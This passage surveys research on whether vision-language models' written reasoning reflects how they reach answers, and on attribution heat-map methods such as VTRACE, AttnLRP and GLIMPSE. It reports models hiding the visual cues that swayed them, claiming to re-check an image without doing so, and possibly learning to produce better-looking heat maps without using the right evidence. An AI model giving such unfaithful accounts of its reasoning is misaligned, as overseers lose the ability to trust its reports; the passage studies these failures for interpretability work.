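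To isolate the effect of a crop's content, Wang and colleagues measured the right option's lead in probability over the most likely wrong option. They compared how much this lead grew after the model's real crop and after a crop of a random place. The difference is the content's contribution, and the rest of the growth comes from making a crop at all. For DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with a random one, so the content contributed only 0.053. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the content contributed 0.198 of the 0.200 increase.

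Even Qwen3-VL-8B usually gained nothing from cropping. In 71% of its runs on V* Bench, either the lead was above 0.95 before the first crop or no crop's content noticeably raised it. The figure was 73% for DeepEyes and 35% for Mini-o3. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) cites a similar result by Yang, Zhu and Huang, who removed the intermediate images from several models and found that the models' gains did not always depend on them.

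One could also make the crops necessary. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) shrinks the full image during training, so that fine details are visible only in the crops. If a model works with the shrunken image, replacing its crops would be a more informative test, because the model could no longer recover the details from the full image.

### Checking each step against the image

Uppaal and colleagues examined the text instead of the crops. They used a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, as a judge. It described the image, then divided each chain of thought into perception steps, such as "the dog is facing left", and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. It compared only the perception steps with the image. The table shows results for four models on MMVP, a set of 300 multiple-choice questions about images.

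| Model | Perception steps that did not match the image | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 11.8% | 50.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Ocean-R1 | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| MM-Eureka | 6.9% | 30.7% |

The model with the most correct answers also had the highest share of wrong perception steps, so accuracy doesn't reliably indicate whether the steps are true. The share also depends on the questions. For ThinkLite-VL, it was 13.4% on another benchmark and 22.0% on one designed to provoke such errors. These figures are approximate because the judge's counts of wrong steps correlated at only 0.69 with those of two human annotators.

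Uppaal and colleagues then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find wrong perception steps and had the original model rewrite them before continuing. For ThinkLite-VL on MMVP, the share of wrong steps fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. For OpenVLThinker, the share fell to 2.3%, but accuracy also fell, to 47.7%.

They call a perception step "faithful" if it is true of the image, whether or not it reflects the model's computation. A true sentence can therefore pass even if it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, as with the phrase-critic's checks of bird descriptions. If a model mistook the red sphere in the gray-block scene for a cylinder, wrote that it was a cylinder and answered "no" for that reason, the sentence would fail the check even though it correctly reports what led to the answer.

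Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, looked for contradictions, which can be detected without judging individual reasoning steps. They showed 12 models pairs of nearly identical images and asked, in separate questions, whether the images were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. In some cases a model's attention was on the right region but its text described the wrong change. Lv and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation, but the model may have misread the region.

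### Influences that the text leaves out

The drop in accuracy after a mistake in the text shows that the text can affect the answer, but not that the text mentions everything else that affects it. *Beyond What They Say*, the study of planted cues mentioned earlier, used 50 pictures in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly named the colour of a polygon. When the researchers added marks to the pictures that endorsed a wrong option, the model chose that option 44 times and failed to mention the marks in 40 of those 44 cases. When they also suggested the wrong option in words, its reasoning mentioned the suggestion in 40 of the 50 cases but the marks in only eight. A reader would usually have learned about the written suggestion but not about the marks, even though the marks alone had been enough to mislead the model.

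The same study found that suggesting an answer could help more than replacing misleading reasoning with sound reasoning. The altered text in the experiment by Liu and colleagues also contained a suggested answer, so the model may have followed the suggestion without following the reasoning around it. A small effect would be just as ambiguous, because the model could have good reason to ignore an altered step. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of text-only models, notes that a model may treat such a step as an inconsistency if it conflicts with the original input.

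Another approach is to compare a model's stated rule with its behaviour. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) did this for judgements of colour and found that people followed their own stated rules but vision-language models did not. Because these judgements have no single right answer, the difficulty of finding one cannot explain the mismatch. Newer models also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less text to compare with their behaviour.

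A model may describe a step that it does not carry out. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about an image and then replaced it with a similar one that changed the correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. The largest model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, normally answered 88.8% of the questions about the new images correctly, but only 34.1% after a swap. When the request to look again came from the user in a separate message, accuracy was 85.4%, so the model could use the new image.

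Models trained to reason at length did worse. The swap lowered the score of the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-32B by 48.3 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version. The earlier text evidently influenced the answer strongly, often more than the image did, which confirms that a chain of thought can be part of the computation. But the sentence about checking the image did not reliably lead to a check. The experiment does not measure how often such sentences mislead readers in practice, because the researchers inserted the sentence themselves and images do not change halfway through in ordinary use.

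## VTRACE, heat maps traced through reasoning steps

An attribution method can produce a heat map for a single word in a chain of thought. If a model writes "there is a red sphere to the left of the block", the method can estimate which parts of the image led to the word "sphere". It uses the model's internal values, so it can help check the text without assuming the text is true. VTRACE, a method from September 2026, also traces the evidence for an answer back through the earlier reasoning words.

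### Attention rollout, Chefer's method and AttnLRP

VTRACE builds on earlier attribution methods for transformers. Each layer updates a token's vector by adding a mixture of other tokens' vectors, weighted by attention. The attention weights in a late layer reveal little about the input because each vector already contains information from many tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with this by combining the layers. Their method, attention rollout, computes a matrix for each layer and multiplies the matrices together:

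A = 0.5 × (attention weights) + 0.5 × I

The identity matrix I represents the part of each vector that the layer carries over unchanged. If the weight from the answer to a word is 0.4, and the weight from that word to an image patch in the layer below is 0.3, the route from the patch through the word to the answer contributes 0.12. Matrix multiplication adds up the contributions of all such routes.

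Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. In the top layer, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and only 0.29 with the raw attention weights. They also warned that rollout favours the start of the sequence in models that generate text, because tokens in these models can attend only to earlier tokens. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative image-text model and found a different distortion, with large artefacts at the last two image patches.

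Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, made the map depend on the answer by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score S with respect to it:

Ā = average over attention heads of max(0, A × ∂S/∂A)

R ← R + Ā × R

Attention heads are parallel sets of attention weights within a layer. R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer adds to it. At the end, one row of R contains a relevance score for every image patch and word. The method sets negative values to zero, which discards evidence against the answer.

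AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps that evidence. It adapts Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to transformers. The older propagation rules did not suit attention, which multiplies two computed values, the attention weight and the token's content. AttnLRP splits the product's relevance equally between them.

The equal split has an odd consequence. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, multiply 2, 3 and 4 in two different orders:

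| Order of calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 = 24 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) = 24 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The function is the same, and setting any of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24, so the relevance scores partly reflect how someone arranged the calculation. You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP, on a text model, with an older variant that sends no relevance through the attention weights. AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion tests, but the older variant agreed better with the effect of removing one word at a time. Methods can therefore rank differently on different reasonable tests, which matters for VTRACE because its main evidence comes from insertion and deletion.

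### Adding up the paths through the reasoning

All three methods treat the words a model has already written as inputs, just like the question. If the answer "yes" depends on the word "sphere", these methods give credit to "sphere" and may give little to the part of the image that led the model to write it. FlashTrace, a 2026 method for text models, addresses this by following the credit back through the reasoning for a limited number of steps. VTRACE, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Tracing the Evidence*, follows it back along every path.

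VTRACE runs the finished response through the model once and fills in a matrix W. The entry for tokens i and j estimates how much token i contributes directly to a later token j. The calculation has four steps:

1. In each layer, find the part of the attention update to token j that comes from token i.
2. If i is an image patch or a word of the prompt, subtract the average for tokens of its kind, which removes whatever all patches or all words have in common.
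3. Measure how far the remainder points in the same direction as the whole update, and set negative values to zero.
4. Average over the layers, then divide every entry of W by the largest one.

The total contribution over all paths is

R = gW + g²W² + g³W³ + … = (I − gW)⁻¹ − I

where g discounts longer paths. Each entry of W² adds up the paths that pass through one token on the way, each entry of W³ those that pass through two, and so on. Tokens contribute only to later tokens, so no path can form a loop and the sum has a last term. The expression on the right gives the same total with a single matrix inversion.

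Suppose that a model answers "yes" to the question about spheres to the left of the small gray block, after writing the words "red" and "sphere". Take the image patch that shows the red sphere. Its direct weight to the answer is 0.05, its weight to "red" is 1.0 and its weight to "sphere" is 0.6. The weights from these words to the answer are 0.4 and 0.5, and for simplicity neither word contributes to the other. With g = 0.5:

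| Path from the patch to "yes" | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Through "red" | 0.5² × 1.0 × 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Through "sphere" | 0.5² × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.075 |
| All paths | | 0.20 |

Another patch with a single path worth 0.12 would rank above this one if we compared only each patch's best path, but below it if we summed all the paths for each patch.

Yuan and colleagues set g to 1 by default, which leaves longer paths undiscounted. The total in the example is then 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.75, and the direct path's share falls from an eighth to a fifteenth. VTRACE's score for a token also includes paths that pass through it from earlier tokens. No tokens come before the patch in this example, so its score equals the total.

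The main illustration of VTRACE uses a photograph of an officer, whose cap is the decisive evidence. The cap influences the target through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among the image's 176 patches, the cap ranks 164th by direct contribution, 51st by its best path and 2nd by all paths combined.

That example was hand-picked, but the general pattern is similar. The image receives 0.7% of the answer's credit when only direct contributions are counted, 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all paths. Some of this increase would probably occur whatever the model had learned. Every path leads backwards and the image comes near the start of the sequence, so longer paths shift credit towards it, much as Abnar and Zuidema warned for rollout. Repeating the calculation with random weights would show how much of the increase comes from this effect.

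VTRACE may also count paths that information could not have taken. Suppose a patch affects the vector for "sphere" only in layer 30, and the answer draws on that vector only in layer 5. The patch's effect comes too late to reach the answer through that vector, but W averages over layers, so VTRACE still multiplies the two weights and counts the path. W also leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer, where the model transforms each token's vector separately. These simplifications make the calculation fast, but they also mean R only estimates influence.

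### Making image and text scores comparable

Attribution methods tend to rank words above image patches. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, neither FlashTrace nor IFR, which measures direct contributions, ranked any image patch among its top ten tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters, punctuation and words from the question. A user could easily conclude that the model had hardly used the picture.

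VTRACE corrects the balance by measuring how much the response depends on the image and on the text as wholes. It hides the image, the prompt text and then both, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the three drops are D_image, D_text and D_both, the image's contribution is

φ_image = ½ × (D_image + D_both − D_text)

and the text's contribution is the same with the two swapped. This is the averaging rule from economics on which SHAP is based. Say the drops are 2, 5 and 6. The image then contributes ½ × (2 + 6 − 5) = 1.5 and the text ½ × (5 + 6 − 2) = 4.5, so the image should get a quarter of the total score. If the patches' scores add up to 10 and the words' scores to 90, VTRACE multiplies every patch's score by 3, which gives 30 and 90.

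With this correction, seven image patches entered the top ten for the picture of the dogs. The correction determines how much credit the image gets overall, but it cannot show which part of the image should get it, because it multiplies every patch's score by the same number.

### Insertion and deletion results

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six visual reasoning benchmarks, including maths problems, exam questions and puzzles. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote one response to each question. The researchers then ran insertion and deletion tests, measuring the probability of the original response after each step. They removed patches by blurring them and words by replacing them with a blank token.

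They compared VTRACE with FlashTrace, IFR, AttnLRP, rollout and three other methods. FlowTracer treats attention as a flow through a network, HETA uses second-order gradients, and ReAGent replaces words and measures how the output changes. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Insertion, image only | Deletion, image only | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text |
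|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| IFR | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| HETA | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |

VTRACE came first on every benchmark with this model. On InternVL3.5-8B, it narrowly lost a few comparisons, for example to attention rollout on image-only insertion for the puzzles (0.617 against 0.622). Its lead did not depend on whether the model had answered correctly.

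The image-only columns are the fairer comparison. VTRACE balances image and text by measuring how the probability of the response changes when parts of the input are hidden. The test measures something close to this, so the balancing gives VTRACE an advantage over the other methods, which do not use it. Balancing does not change the order of the patches, so it cannot affect the image-only results.

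The sum over paths accounts for most of the gain. Removing it lowered the insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the balancing lowered it only to 0.602 and leaving the averages in lowered it only to 0.599. *Tokengeist* (2026) provides similar evidence for text-based agents, from a test where the true sources of each response were known. Tracing attribution back turn by turn through conversations, with average attention as the measure of influence, raised the share of true sources found on one benchmark from 18% to 87%.

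All of VTRACE's scores are based on the probability of text that the model has already written. Even when the researchers blur the image, the model predicts each word with all the preceding words of its original response available. Once "red sphere" appears in the text, the model can predict a later "sphere" from the text alone. The score is also an average over the whole response, and the final answer may be only one word in hundreds. A patch can therefore rank high because it helps the model describe the scene, even if the answer would be the same without it.

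### GLIMPSE and the return to a single map

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, also computes a heat map for each generated word, using attention weights multiplied by gradients as Chefer and colleagues did, but then merges the maps into one. Each word's weight in the merged map is proportional to

(the model's probability for the word) × (the word's average relevance to the question)

Suppose the model writes "block" with a probability of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.2, and "sphere" with a probability of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.1. The products are 0.18 and 0.06, so the map for "block" gets 75% of the weight in the merged map and the map for "sphere" gets 25%. The merged map would be the same if the model had written the words in the opposite order with the same probabilities, relevances and individual maps. Although GLIMPSE computes the separate maps, the merged map has the fault that Hu and colleagues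 saw in single heat maps.

The separate maps can be more useful than the merged one. One model wrongly listed noodles among the food in some dishes. The map for "noodles" highlighted a region with nothing like noodles in it, which could alert a user to the mistake. The merged map gives that word little weight because the model had low confidence in it, which makes the map tidier but hides the doubtful step.

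Shen tested GLIMPSE on a Qwen2.5-VL model with 32 billion parameters, using questions and human maps from the blurred-image experiment described earlier. The table shows the results for the top 30% of patches.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People's own maps | 0.589 | 0.502 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Chefer's method, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 |
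| Chefer's method, all layers | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Attention rollout | 0.901 | 0.133 |

The human maps contain no information about the model, yet they beat GLIMPSE on both measures, so GLIMPSE must be missing regions that affect the response. Chefer's method did much better when it used only the last 12 layers, which shows how much the results depend on such details. Shen attributes the improvement to avoiding noise that builds up in the early layers of a deep model.

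### Saliency-R1 and heat maps as a reward

One could use heat maps to change the reasoning instead of explaining it. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = accuracy + format + share of the heat map inside a box

People drew the box around the part of the image needed to answer the question. The share of the heat map that falls inside the box is the same quantity as mass accuracy in CLEVR-XAI. The method computes the heat map by multiplying the attention from the answer to the reasoning words by the attention from the reasoning words to the image. Only evidence that passes through the written reasoning counts, so a model that answers directly from the image gets little credit.

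| Model | Share of the map inside the box | Highest point inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the heat-map reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with the heat-map reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

The heat-map reward also raised accuracy by an average of 1.5% across nine benchmarks. A version rewarded only for the heat map, not for right answers, did almost as well as the full version. In earlier work with HINT, however, random maps improved accuracy as much as human ones, so a control with randomly placed boxes would help show whether the position of the boxes matters. The figures in the table also measure what the training rewarded, so a model could learn to produce better-looking maps without relying more on the right region. This happened to some extent with the penalised heat maps in the clothing experiment.

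Gong and colleagues chose their heat map for speed and concede that it "may not be the most faithful". It covers only paths through one reasoning word. They ignore other indirect effects, citing research that found them minor, but some of that research was on CLIP, which does not generate reasoning text. Removing the longer paths lowered VTRACE's scores more than any other change did, which suggests that indirect effects matter much more when a model reasons at length.

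### A map for every written step

VTRACE meets part of the 2018 objection. R has a column for every token, so once the matrix exists, a map for each word costs almost nothing. Computing attributions for all the generated words instead of one short passage raised the typical time from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. Suppose a model answers the gray-block question by writing "The small gray block is in the middle. To its left is a red sphere. Yes." Ideally, the maps would look like this:

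| Word | Parts of the image | Earlier words |
|---|---|---|
| "block" | The block | "small", "gray" |
| "sphere" | The red sphere and the block | "block", "left" |
| "Yes" | The red sphere and the block | "sphere", "left" |

The traced heat maps show the order in which the objects came up, which a single heat map cannot, and they link the sphere to the block. They resemble the sequence of maps from Stack-NMN, but VTRACE works on an ordinary model not designed to be transparent.

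The maps still do not show which operation the model performed. A model might answer both "Is the sphere left of the block?" and "Is the block left of the sphere?" by first writing "The sphere is left of the block". It would then have to compare that sentence with the question to answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The maps for the two answers could highlight the same words and the same objects. A high score for "left" shows only that the word had an influence, not how the model used it.

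VTRACE makes no separate map for steps that the model does not write down. A model may carry out several operations in different layers while producing a single word, and W averages over those layers. Yuan and colleagues also found that VTRACE can miss important regions that the written reasoning does not clearly reflect. In one example, about the ball closest to a snooker player, it assigned some of the score to the player and the edge of the table and did slightly worse than AttnLRP.

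Each column of R also sums contributions over paths, as a gradient does, so the total of 0.20 in the example could come from three paths or from one. W keeps the links separate, so a user could look up the individual paths, but it contains only positive contributions. If the block supported the answer along one path and counted against it along another, VTRACE would record only the support. *DeltaTrace* (2026) computes signed attributions for text models that reason.

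A map for one word can also pick up evidence that belongs to another. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that maps for words in image captions share patterns with the maps for preceding words, and it subtracts the shared part. This makes sense for a caption that lists unrelated objects. But in the gray-block question, the block's influence on the word "sphere" is part of the evidence that the model used the relation between the block and the sphere, so subtracting it could remove what a user wants to see.

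The insertion and deletion results do not show whether the maps for individual steps are right, because the main tests scored one ranking for the whole response. CLEVR would allow a stricter test, since its programs specify which objects each step should select. One could compare the maps for "block" and "sphere" with the locations of those objects, then remove each object, let the model write a new response and check whether the answer changes as it should.
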